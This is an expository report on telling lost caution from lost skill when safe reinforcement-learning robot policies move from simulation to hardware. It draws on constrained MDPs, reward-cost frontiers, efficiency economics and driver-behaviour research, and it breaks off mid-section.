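# Telling lost caution from lost skill when robot policies move from simulation to hardware

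## What a robot safety result measures

Engineers often train a robot's policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. A policy is a learned rule that turns the robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, distances to nearby objects) into actions. After transfer, a policy can do its task worse, and it can also break safety constraints that it satisfied in simulation.

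*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case with a remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles and staying inside a rectangular arena. Hitting an obstacle added the car's kinetic energy to a running cost, so faster crashes added more, and every time step outside the arena added 1. The policy kept its cost within the limit in simulation but went far over it on the real car, which also often overshot the goal.

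The cost total is consistent with three explanations. The car may have become less careful, it may have become less skilled and unable to stop where intended, or a real floor may be harder to drive on safely, whoever drives. The total also doesn't distinguish more collisions from faster ones.

### Training in simulation

Policies like the car's come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward (a score for doing the task) and shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives two reasons for training in simulation. The program can try unsafe policies with no real risk, and simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to gather.

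No simulator matches the machine exactly, so engineers commonly use domain randomization, which means training one policy across many simulator settings for quantities such as friction, mass or motor strength, in the hope that the real robot falls within the range. For example, in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm with 20% noise on its observations and with joint stiffness and damping values anywhere between 10 and 1000. They also note that wide ranges tend to give robust but inefficient policies.

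Domain randomization does not guarantee safety on hardware. In its usual form, it limits the average cost across simulator settings. Suppose there are two equally likely settings, the policy incurs a cost of 1 in one and 8 in the other, and the limit is 5. The average is 4.5, so the policy passes. If the real robot resembles the second setting, the cost on hardware will be 8, even though the policy has not changed. The real robot may also fall outside the simulated range altogether. The simulated cars in As and colleagues' training used a simplified model with no interaction between tyre and ground. When the team tested policies in a second simulator that included tyre forces, the policies exceeded the limit. They still exceeded it after the team widened the training range for the throttle from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, presumably because varying the throttle cannot make up for missing tyre forces.

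Transfer is "zero-shot" if the policy gets no further training on the physical robot. The race car test was zero-shot, as were the tests in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which put constraint-trained policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Josifovski's group instead continued training on its physical arm. Zero-shot transfer makes diagnosis easier because the policy is identical before and after. If the robot behaves less carefully on hardware, it must be because the policy is receiving different observations or because the same actions are having different effects.

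### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard mathematical frame for these experiments is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t the robot is in some state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The step yields a reward r_t and, separately, a cost c_t, which counts or weighs constraint violations. For a policy π, two totals matter:

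J(π) = the expected sum of γ^t · r_t

C(π) = the expected sum of γ^t · c_t

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less (some benchmarks omit it). The training problem is to maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where a person chooses the cost limit d in advance.

Both totals are expectations that depend on the policy and the environment. Tangri and Calliess model the simulator and the real system as two decision processes with the same reward and cost functions, which differ only in how states follow one another and where episodes start. The race car's result is then C_sim(π) ≤ d < C_real(π), where π is the same policy in both environments. As and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, the real cost cannot exceed the simulated cost by more than a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real motion in the states the policy visits.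 The size of the rise therefore depends partly on the policy, and the limit on it is lower for a policy that stays in situations the simulator models accurately.

Because the limit applies to expected cost, a policy that causes no harm in ninety-nine episodes and a great deal in the hundredth can still satisfy C(π) ≤ d. Some designers therefore constrain the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes.

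A cost measures only what the designer chose to count. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which the nearest obstacle is closer than a "danger" distance, well before any contact. In the paper's simulated tests, the method with the lowest average cost (1.17) collided in 4.0% of runs, while another with an average cost of 1.52 collided in 1.7%. The spreads are wide enough that I would not rely on the ranking, but cost and collisions are plainly different quantities. The paper also reports a "safety rate", the share of evaluated states in which every action the policy might take under bounded sensor error stays within set margins. One baseline had a safety rate of 94.3% and crashed in 36% of its runs.

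### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

A simpler design, used for many robots, subtracts a penalty for each violation from the reward and trains the policy to maximize the difference. *SLAC* (2025), a method that pre-trains in simulation before learning on a real robot, combines penalties for collisions, excessive force, large actions and abrupt changes in action into a single reward.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the objection with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the best policy. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. A common method is to maximize J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where J(π) is the policy's expected reward, C(π) is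 its expected cost, d is the cost limit and λ ≥ 0 is the fine. The procedure raises λ when the cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d, so that the reward counts for more again.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the technical paper behind that release, explains more generally that there is no known formula for converting a safety requirement into the right penalty that a designer could check before training. A penalty that is too small gives unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the robot from learning anything.

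Sometimes no fixed penalty works. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example: minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where 0 < ε < 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If we replace the constraint with a penalty and minimize cos x + c·sin x, then for any c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint as much as possible. For any c above 1 the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than required but gives the worst possible value of the objective. A robot with this kind of trade-off would come out of training either reckless or timid. The paper also raises a concern about accountability, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement just as raising d does, but can pass for routine tuning.

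*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), however, proves that under certain conditions there is always a finite penalty that enforces safety without spoiling the optimal solution. Any larger penalty also works, although the smallest one is often impossible to compute. I think this is compatible with the cosine example, because the result concerns avoiding failure altogether, whereas a cost limit usually permits some violations. In practice, large penalties can make training noisier and the resulting policy overly conservative, according to *CSPO* (2026). *ROSARL* (2023) argues that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function, so a designer who adds one has two hard problems. That seems right, and separating the two scores does not fix a badly chosen cost.

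Scoring the task and safety separately makes a result easier to interpret. If a robot's combined score falls from 50 in simulation to 40 on hardware, it may have done less of the task, hit more things, or both. With two scores, an observer can tell which. Engineers can also log violations separately for a policy trained on a single combined reward, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that there is then no stated level to check the count against.

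### Vision-language-action models

Much recent robotics work uses vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction ("put the bottle in the rack") and output robot actions. Well-known ones include RT-2, OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T. Researchers mostly rank them by success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Success rate can leave out a lot, because an attempt still counts as a success if the robot knocks over the salt on its way to the bottle.

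*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-scored attempts from two existing simulated benchmarks, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchen tasks. It checked each attempt against whichever of eight kinds of constraint applied to the task. For example, contact force had to stay under 200 newtons, bystander objects could move no more than 5 millimetres, and a carried object could tilt no more than 15 degrees unless the task required tilting it. It then computed the safety rate, which is the share of attempts with no violation; the share of attempts that were unsafe successes, in which the robot completed the task but violated a constraint; and a severity score for the worst violation. A contact force of 300 newtons scores 0.5 for severity, and 400 or more scores 1. Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet between 18% and 28% of their attempts were unsafe.

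OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe success on the tabletop tasks, 10.8%, but largely because many of its unsafe attempts also failed. Its severity score was among the three worst.

Other benchmarks measure safety differently. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts adding cost when the robot enters a warning zone, before any violation, and records how long the robot stays there. It also sorts every attempt into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests physical constraints separately from reasoning about what is hazardous. Any policy can be scored after the fact, even if its training involved no cost signal. Unusually, SafeVLA trains a VLA model under an explicit cost constraint, and Fan and colleagues single it out as one of the first methods to do so. If a model never had such training, a violation on hardware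 may show that it lacked caution to begin with rather than that it lost caution in the move from simulation.

### What differs between simulator and machine

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that people tend to confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. A robust policy can have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large, so the performance gap does not measure the reality gap.

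Their survey lists many sources of the reality gap. The ones that matter most for safety are roughly these:

- **Sensing.** Simulators often add simple random noise of fixed size. Real depth sensors lose data at the edges of objects, and their errors vary with distance and surface.
- **Delay.** Simulated motors typically respond at once. Real ones lag, and so do the electronics and communication links in front of them, which makes fast movements late or jerky.
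- **Friction and contact.** Simulators simplify how surfaces stick, slip and deform, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality.
- **Object properties.** Real objects bend, weigh more or less than expected, and have shapes that the simulated versions only approximate.

Small omissions from a simulation can hide unsafe behaviour. *Into My Arms* (2026), which covers carrying objects and people with a robot called AIREC, reports that some policies learned to push hard against a wheelchair while setting down their load. The simulated chair was fixed in place, but a real one would have tipped. The engineers enlarged the chair's simulated outline so that the robot learned to stay clear of it. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026), the simulated gripper lacked a coupler. A 2-centimetre limit on the gripper's movement had kept forces below 30 newtons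 in simulation, but with the coupler present the same policies could squeeze too hard.

The way violations are measured may also change. Aljalbout's group points out that simulated rewards often rely on information such as exact collisions, which nobody can observe directly on a real robot. If violations on hardware are detected with cameras or force sensors instead, some of a rise or fall in the count may come from the change in measurement. Real robots also have safety stops that simulators usually leave out, and these alter behaviour in ways that did not occur in training.

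### What a rise in violations could mean

Suppose the count is right and violations have increased. If the robot has become less careful, it can still detect and avoid the hazard, but it no longer gives up speed or progress to do so. The natural fix is to make it more cautious, by retraining with a lower cost limit or by adding cost in situations where the simulator is unreliable. If the robot has become less able, it slows down for the obstacle as before but misjudges the distance or brakes too late. It then needs a better simulator, better sensors or practice on the machine. Josifovski's group had the arm practice on hardware, and cut the safety limit to a tenth of its earlier value during that training. If the world is harder, even the best possible policy would incur more cost for the same reward, as any driver would on ice. Retraining cannot remove that extra cost, so the remaining options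 are to allow more room or time, change the equipment, or accept a different limit.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a successful repair does not show which ones were. The team with the missing coupler solved its problem by tightening the limit on gripper movement, because retraining for such a small part seemed inefficient. This made the robot more cautious, but the fault lay in the simulator's model of the hand. A repair to caution can also fall short. On the race car, lowering the training limit to zero reduced the safety cost measured on the real car but did not bring it within bounds. For the wheelchair, a lower limit might have changed nothing, because a simulated chair that cannot move never tips, however hard the robot pushes.

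## Defining caution and skill so that they can come apart

To tell whether the race car became less careful or less able, we need a measure of caution that doesn't already include skill. We can compare the policy with the best that any policy could have done in the same environment. This is more useful than counting violations, which doesn't separate caution from skill. Speed and distance from obstacles are little better than a violation count, because a robot with good brakes can pass closer at the same risk.

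### The attainable frontier

For an environment E, the attainable frontier is the function

F_E(c) = the highest J_E(π) that any policy π can reach with C_E(π) ≤ c

where J_E(π) and C_E(π) are the policy's expected reward and cost in that environment. On a graph with cost along the bottom and reward up the side, F_E is a curve that never falls from left to right, because a looser limit still admits every policy that a tighter one admits. No policy can lie above it.

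Skill is closeness to this curve. A policy with cost c and reward J has a shortfall of F_E(c) − J, which is zero for a perfectly skilled policy. Caution is a disposition to give up task reward for lower expected cost. More cautious policies sit further left along the curve, where both expected cost and reward are lower. A harder world has a lower curve.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) studies essentially this curve under the name "perturbation function" and proves that it is concave, meaning that each extra unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the unit before it. The curve is concave because policies can be mixed. Suppose one policy has cost 10 and reward 60, and another has cost 20 and reward 75. A robot that chose between them by coin toss before each episode would average a cost of 15 and a reward of 67.5, so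 the frontier at cost 15 is at least 67.5. Instead of using a coin toss, the proof averages how often the two policies take each action in each state and shows that some single policy reproduces those averages.

Paternain and colleagues also show that varying a fixed penalty weight and varying a cost limit trace the same curve. This is consistent with the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, in which no fixed penalty gave the right answer, because that example requires a single value of x. If we allow mixtures of x = 0 and x = π/2, a penalty weight of exactly 1 makes every mixture equally good, including the one that meets the limit. But that mixture meets the limit only on average, and it violates the constraint as badly as possible in a fraction ε of attempts.

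The definition also depends on which policies count as "any policy". A policy that knew the exact position of every obstacle could beat all policies that rely on the robot's camera. If the comparison includes such a policy, a poor camera counts as lost skill. The same camera lowers the curve and counts as a harder world if the comparison includes only policies that use the robot's own sensors and motors. The rest of this report uses the narrower comparison, which seems more useful for judging a policy because retraining cannot recover information the camera never captured.

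Skill can also depend on memory. As et al. note that when the physics varies between simulated worlds, the best policy may need to use the history of the episode, although for simplicity they train policies that react only to the current state. A car that has already detected its tyres slipping could brake earlier at the next corner. If the car's computer could store that history, failing to use it is a shortfall in skill.

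### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. In simulation, a policy has cost 10 and reward 80, which puts it on the simulated frontier. On hardware, the same policy has cost 20 and reward 70. Suppose we also know that the real frontier is a straight line from cost 10 and reward 60 to cost 20 and reward 75, so each extra unit of cost allows 1.5 more units of reward.

About 3.3 units of the 10-unit rise in cost come from lost skill. On the real frontier, a reward of 70 requires a cost of 10 + (70 − 60)/1.5, or about 16.7, so a perfectly skilled policy could have earned the same reward with 3.3 fewer units of cost. The other 6.7 units come from a change of position.

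We could instead hold cost fixed. At cost 20 the best attainable reward is 75 and the policy earned 70, so the skill loss is 5 units of reward. The policy's position is then 20 rather than 16.7, so the whole rise in cost from 10 to 20 is a change of position, and none of it is attributed to lost skill, compared with a third when reward was held fixed. Both calculations are correct, so an engineer who reports such a split has to say which quantity was held fixed.

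Holding cost fixed has the advantage of giving the harder world its own entry:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| From the simulated frontier to the real one, at cost 10 | 80 → 60 |
| Along the real frontier, from cost 10 to cost 20 | 60 → 75 |
| From the real frontier down to the policy, at cost 20 | 75 → 70 |

Reward fell by 10, from 80 to 70. The harder world lowered it by 20, accepting more cost raised it by 15, and poor skill lowered it by 5. Someone who saw only the overall fall might blame the policy for all 10, when the policy's shortfall is 5.

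A policy can change position without becoming less cautious. Suppose that training in simulation ended with a fine of λ = 1, so that avoiding one unit of cost was worthwhile only if it took less than one unit of reward. On the real frontier, avoiding a unit of cost takes 1.5 units of reward, so a perfectly skilled policy with the same fine would also move to cost 20 or beyond. It would value safety as much as before, and only the available trade-off would have changed. With a fine of 2, it would have stayed at cost 10 or below, and a move to cost 20 would show a drop in the value placed on safety.

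So "equally cautious" can mean incurring the same cost or applying the same exchange rate. Whoever set the limit cares about the cost, since a steady exchange rate doesn't by itself make people near the robot safer. Applying the same exchange rate is closer to what we mean when we call a person careful.

### Farrell's version of the split

Economists have used a similar split since 1957, when Michael Farrell proposed a way to measure the efficiency of businesses. *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004) describes the two parts of his measure. Technical efficiency means not wasting resources, and allocative efficiency means choosing the right mix of resources given their prices. A firm that uses 10 workers and 10 machines per unit of output when 8 of each would do has a technical efficiency of 0.8. If the cheapest workable mix would cost 10% less than 8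 of each at current prices, the firm's allocative efficiency is 0.9, and its overall efficiency is the product, 0.72.

Skill corresponds to technical efficiency, and position along the frontier corresponds to the choice of mix. A harder world corresponds to technical change, which King (1980), in *The Frontier Production Function*, treats as a movement of the frontier itself, separate from how close any firm comes to it. King points out that a line fitted through the average firm can't separate the two. The average improves when every firm gets better, and also when the worst firms close. An average over robot policies would have the same weakness.

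Here too, the split depends on direction. Ray and Yang (2022), in *Decomposition of Profit Efficiency under Alternative Definitions of Technical Efficiency*, explain that an inefficient firm can reach the frontier by several routes, each giving a different split. In one of their examples, a firm can produce at most 2√x units of output from x units of input, and it produces 4 from 9. It could have produced 6, so its efficiency measured by output is 67%. But it needed only 4 units of input to produce 4 units of output, so its efficiency measured by input is 44%. A compromise route, found by maximizing the combined proportional improvement, ends at an input of about 5.1 and an output of 4.5. Aparicio (2013) also finds that both kinds of efficiency score differ significantly depending on the approach.

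The analogy fails in one respect, because market prices determine the right mix of inputs for a firm, but collisions have no market price. A robot at cost 20 is in the wrong position only relative to a limit or a fine that somebody chose. We can tell from a robot's position that it trades more safety for speed than it did in simulation, but not whether the earlier trade was correct.

### Estimating an unknown frontier

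The real frontier was known in the invented example, but it is almost never known for a physical robot. As and colleagues compare their policies with the optimal reward only in simulated test worlds, where they have full access to the physics. On the real race car, they had five trials per policy and no optimum to compare with.

The best observed performance can stand in for the true frontier. Farrell did this for firms by plotting each one and joining those that used the least input per unit of output, as King describes. For robots, engineers could run several policies on the same machine and join the best combinations of cost and reward. The frontier is concave, so apart from measurement error it lies on or above the joined line, and the estimated skill loss is a lower bound on the true loss.

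It can be a poor one. Suppose the straight line in the invented example came from testing two other policies, at (10, 60) and (20, 75), and someone then tests a third and finds cost 15 and reward 72. A reward of 70 is now attainable at a cost of about 14.2, so lost skill accounts for 5.8 of the 10 extra units of cost, up from 3.3, and position accounts for the other 4.2. Most of the rise is now attributed to lost skill instead of position, even though the robot under study has not changed.

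*Safe Score Matching* (2026) compares two kinds of policy trained under the same expected-cost formulation. One draws its actions from a bell curve. The other, a diffusion policy, starts with random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. The diffusion policy earned more reward at lower cost. Treating the bell-curve policy as the best attainable would therefore have set the frontier too low and given that policy a perfect score for skill. The comparison also shows that better skill can lower cost without any change in how the training weighs safety.

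If every policy comes from the same simulator, they may all share a weakness, such as poor handling of tyre slip. The line joining the best of them will then be too low everywhere, and the shared weakness will look like a harder environment. It therefore seems worth comparing them with a policy from a different source, perhaps a human operator with a remote control. The operator need not be especially good, but should have the same camera view as the policies, or the comparison will also reflect the difference in view.

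### The same weights in a different world

Zero-shot transfer does not change a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the move to hardware cannot have removed any caution stored in them. If such a robot has "lost caution", this can only mean that the same policy produces a different trade-off between reward and cost on hardware than it did in simulation.

Thin safety margins are a likely cause of this. Suppose a simulated car approaches an obstacle at 2 metres per second and has learned to start braking 0.6 metres away. If its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second each second, it stops in 0.5 metres, with 10 centimetres to spare. On a slicker real floor, the brakes might slow it by only 2.5 metres per second each second. The car then needs 0.8 metres to stop, and hits the obstacle. Training under a cost limit encourages thin margins because extra room that doesn't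 reduce violations in the simulator only loses reward. A policy exactly on the simulated frontier therefore has no spare room to stop on a slicker floor.

Whether this is lost caution or lost skill depends on how much reward the car would have lost by braking earlier. If a good driver on the slick floor could stop in time with almost no loss of reward, the car is well below the real frontier and has mostly lost skill. If stopping in time would mean driving very slowly through the whole course, the car may be close to the frontier, at a less cautious point. For a single obstacle, starting to brake 30 centimetres earlier adds very little time, so lost skill is more likely.

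Some policies can change their behaviour while their weights stay fixed. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies that also take their interaction history and a budget for future cost as inputs. An operator can move such a policy along its reward–cost trade-off by changing the budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield, a separate module that checks the policy's proposed actions. This shield makes an action less likely if its predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget.

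After a short period of adaptation, the shield raised reward on four of five benchmarks and matched or lowered average cost on all five. The four increases in reward are gains in skill for the policy and shield together, because moving along a frontier cannot raise reward without raising cost. On the fifth benchmark, cost and reward both fell, as they would with greater caution, although some of the lost reward could be due to lost skill.

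For policies whose inputs include the past, the argument from unchanged weights holds in a weaker form. The rule is the same, but the robot may behave less carefully in its tenth minute than in its first because it has a different history to act on.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses "caution" in a different sense, to mean choosing a safe action in an unfamiliar situation when nobody has specified in advance what is unsafe. For example, a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time should slow down. In the paper's simplest experiment, a program looked at handwritten digits and earned 1 for naming a digit correctly, 0 for a wrong answer, or a guaranteed 0.25 for choosing an option that amounted to asking for help. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing. A program that chose the highest estimated reward asked for help less than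 2% of the time. Another version learned many different reward estimates and planned for the worst of every twenty. It asked for help 89% of the time when it planned for one picture at a time, but only 29% when it planned for all the clothing pictures together.

This kind of caution concerns what a policy does outside the simulation it was trained in, so it is not a point on the simulated frontier. A policy can have a very low cost in simulation and still fail to respond at all to unfamiliar conditions, and this failure will show only on hardware. That is a good reason not to treat cost in simulation as a complete measure of caution. However, Mohammedalamen and colleagues studied only uncertainty about rewards, while a robot mostly meets uncertain dynamics after transfer. They say that caution about uncertain dynamics needs further investigation.

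### Hard cases

A robot arm that has to lift a cup from beside a lit candle, but rarely reaches the cup, has a cost close to zero. This puts it at the far left of the graph, among the most cautious policies. It is also far below the frontier, so our definition of skill correctly classes it as unskilled. But if we measured caution by cost alone, we would wrongly class the arm as cautious, even though it gives up no reward that it could have earned. OpenVLA-7B's low rate of unsafe success similarly reflected a lack of skill.

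If better training teaches an arm to reach a cup beside a candle, its total cost may rise without any loss of caution, because the arm is near the candle more often. Position is therefore evidence of caution only when the robot could have received more reward by taking more risk. One practical remedy is to look at the episodes with engagement, in which the robot starts to act on the task object and so could violate a constraint.

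A robot that fails to detect the hazard is harder to classify. One delivery robot might miss a glass door in its camera data, drive at full speed, do well on most deliveries and sometimes hit the glass. Another might detect the door and drive at full speed anyway. Both might have cost 30 and reward 90, and if full speed is the best way to earn reward at that cost, both are on the frontier. On the graph, both count as skilled and incautious, which is wrong for the first robot if its camera data contained faint signs of the glass. That robot failed at perception, and it might have slowed down at once if it had detected the door.

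Here the outcome on the graph does not show the underlying disposition. Work on how trained systems fail in new settings separates goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) from capability misgeneralization (a breakdown of competence), and the two delivery robots would be hard to sort this way from the graph alone. Telling them apart requires finding out whether each robot registered the door, which a more precise plot of cost against reward would not show.

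Slowing down can also make a robot better at its task. On the real race car, As and colleagues found that their method produced slower, more conservative policies, which avoided the overshooting seen with ordinary domain randomization. These policies had lower cost and earned more reward. Moving along a frontier toward lower cost can never raise reward, so at least part of this improvement must be a gain in skill, even though the training method was designed to make the policy more careful.

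The distinction affects what we should expect from further training. If slow driving already earns more reward on the real floor, better training for reward alone should also produce it, provided the simulator reproduces the overshoot. A robot that slows down only as much as its accuracy requires gives up no reward for safety.

The same reasoning covers a robot that avoids collisions only because they delay it. Its reward includes no collision penalty, but backing away from a wall makes it arrive late and earn less. The frontier stops rising at some cost c*, because violations beyond that point no longer help with the task. A perfectly skilled policy that maximizes only reward gains nothing by going beyond c*, so staying at c* shows no caution, however few collisions that means. Caution begins at costs c below c*, where it gives up F(c*) − F(c) in reward.

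Suppose the real frontier in the invented example levels off at cost 25 and reward 78. A robot on the frontier at cost 20 and reward 75 would give up 3 units of reward for safety. If the frontier instead levelled off at cost 20, a robot with the same cost and reward would give up nothing.

The value of c* can also change between simulation and hardware. A simulated wall may stop the robot, while a real cardboard box slides away and barely slows it. A robot that avoided walls to save time would then have no reason to avoid boxes. If it were retrained on the real machine for reward alone, it might start driving into them. In zero-shot transfer its weights are fixed, so it may keep avoiding boxes for a while even though this no longer earns reward, and an observer could easily mistake the habit for caution.

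### Drivers, errors and violations

Traffic researchers have made much the same distinction for human drivers. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations. Errors and violations fell into separate statistical groups, and violations declined with age while errors did not. De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, list several similar distinctions from the literature, including the one between driving skill and driving style. Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, distinguishes what a driver can do from what a driver does.

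Evans argues that extra skill doesn't necessarily make ordinary driving safer, because drivers set their own pace and can use the skill to drive faster. The evidence includes a comparison of licensed amateur racing drivers with other drivers of the same age and sex in three US states. The racing drivers had higher rates of violations and crashes in all twelve comparisons. They also drove more, though that didn't explain the whole difference, and racing may attract risk-takers. But among Helsinki bus and tram drivers, whose schedules were fixed, those who scored better on performance tests had fewer crashes.

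Something similar can happen when a robot trains under a cost limit. If a better controller brings the cost below the limit, the training procedure lowers the penalty on cost, and the policy can use its new skill to go faster until the cost is back at the limit. A more skilled robot may then be no safer, because the procedure is designed to trade the added safety for speed.

Evidence is mixed on whether violations or errors cause accidents. *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (Parker, Reason and colleagues, 1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and found that violations predicted accidents while errors did not. The later meta-analysis by de Winter and colleagues, with more than 57,000 participants for each measure, found that both correlated weakly with self-reported accidents (0.13 for violations and 0.09 for errors). Only violations correlated with higher recorded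 speed. Weak correlations are expected when accidents are rare. In a simulation in the same meta-analysis, where drivers averaged 0.16 accidents each, even a perfect measure of a driver's underlying risk correlated at only 0.37 with the number of accidents. Five or ten trials of a robot have the same problem if violations are rare.

Mattsson (2019), in *Network models of driver behavior*, objects to treating "violation-proneness" as a cause of violations because the explanation is circular. Violations can also produce errors, as when a speeding driver misses something that a slower driver would have seen. Likewise, "low caution" describes where a robot policy sits on its trade-off, and the explanation has to come from its training, sensors or surroundings. A robot that drives faster on hardware may also see less because its images blur, in which case the change in its position on the trade-off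 also reduces its skill.

Official driving records also don't fully separate caution from skill. In the data that de Winter and colleagues review, speeding offences fall steeply with age, but offences at signs and signals stay about level after age 30. They suggest this is probably because many older drivers who run a red light never saw it.

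## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Even a long driving record may not show which drivers ignore red lights and which fail to see them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete description of what an agent does in every situation leaves open what it is aiming at and how well it pursues that aim. They were worried about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies almost unchanged to robot policies.

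### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two parts. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's abilities and errors. A perfect planner returns the best policy for any reward function. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows π and the environment perfectly.

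Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) explains the behaviour. For example, a robot that avoids every pedestrian could have a reward function that favours hitting pedestrians and a planner bad enough to avoid them all.

Most people would reject that planner as contrived, and the usual way to reject contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs, all built from the policy itself:

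| Planner | Reward | What a collision would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns π | Zero everywhere | Nothing, because the robot has no aims |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | The robot did exactly what it aimed to do |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | A mistake, like everything else the robot does |

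These pairs are absurd but short. The shortest program that outputs a pair explaining π can be extended to output π itself by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs, so each is longer than the simplest possible explanation by at most a small constant. Similarly, the mirror image of any pair, in which the reward function and the planner both change sign, needs very little extra code. The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, since a contrived language could make any chosen pair short. Even if running time counts as well as length, a preference for simplicity does not identify the right pair.

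The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but it does not show that the true pair is any further away. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and only for people, which makes this the weakest step in the argument. They argue that human biases take a great deal of numerical detail to describe, that cultures disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer aims from behaviour. These points suggest that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour.

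The conjecture is probably false for some robots. A robot that plans by searching for the highest-scoring route contains a planner and a reward function, and its code may be the shortest description of what it does. But the mirror-image result doesn't depend on the conjecture. The explanation that a robot aims to crash and always picks the worst route for that aim is about as simple as the explanation that it aims not to crash and plans properly. Neither simplicity nor the robot's behaviour justifies choosing the second explanation, even though everyone would choose it.

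### Two robots with one record

The practical problem is to tell a careful but clumsy robot from a careless but able one, and a count of collisions alone cannot do this. A robot that aims to pass obstacles at half a metre but steers erratically might hit 4 in every 100, and so might a robot that steers well but aims to pass at two centimetres. A recording of their paths would separate these two, because the first robot's paths would be scattered.

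Two robots can differ in both caution and skill and still produce identical recordings. In an invented example, a delivery robot passes a parked trolley at one of three speeds. Robot A estimates the risk of a collision correctly and chooses its speed as if each collision carried a fine of 50. Robot B chooses as if the fine were 200, but it estimates the risk at a quarter of its true value.

| Speed | Reward | True collision risk | Reward minus expected fine, as A judges it | The same, as B judges it |
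|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 8 | 4% | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | 10 | 10% | 5 | 5 |

Both robots choose medium speed and hit the trolley on 4% of passes. B is the more careful robot, but it is bad at judging risk. With accurate perception, it would have driven slowly, because slow driving would be worth 3 to it and medium speed 0.

Only the product of the fine and the perceived risk affects the choice, and this product is the same for A (50 × 1) and B (200 × ¼). As long as B underestimates every risk by the same factor, an observer can't distinguish the robots by collecting a longer record, changing the reward for speed, or replacing the trolley with a wall. Comparing the robots with the attainable frontier doesn't distinguish them either, because they have the same cost and the same reward. A preference for simplicity makes matters slightly worse, because it favours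 explanation A, which needs no error factor, and would lead an observer to mistake B's poor perception for carelessness.

Behaviour would not settle the question even if B's errors were uneven. Suppose B underestimated the risk of hitting glass but not metal. It would then behave as if hitting glass mattered less, which would be odd for a robot whose training penalised both equally. But a robot that had learned to give glass collisions less weight would behave in the same way.

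### Assumptions that would break the tie

Settling the question also requires assumptions about aims or planning that observation cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". People must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody else has made a mistake.

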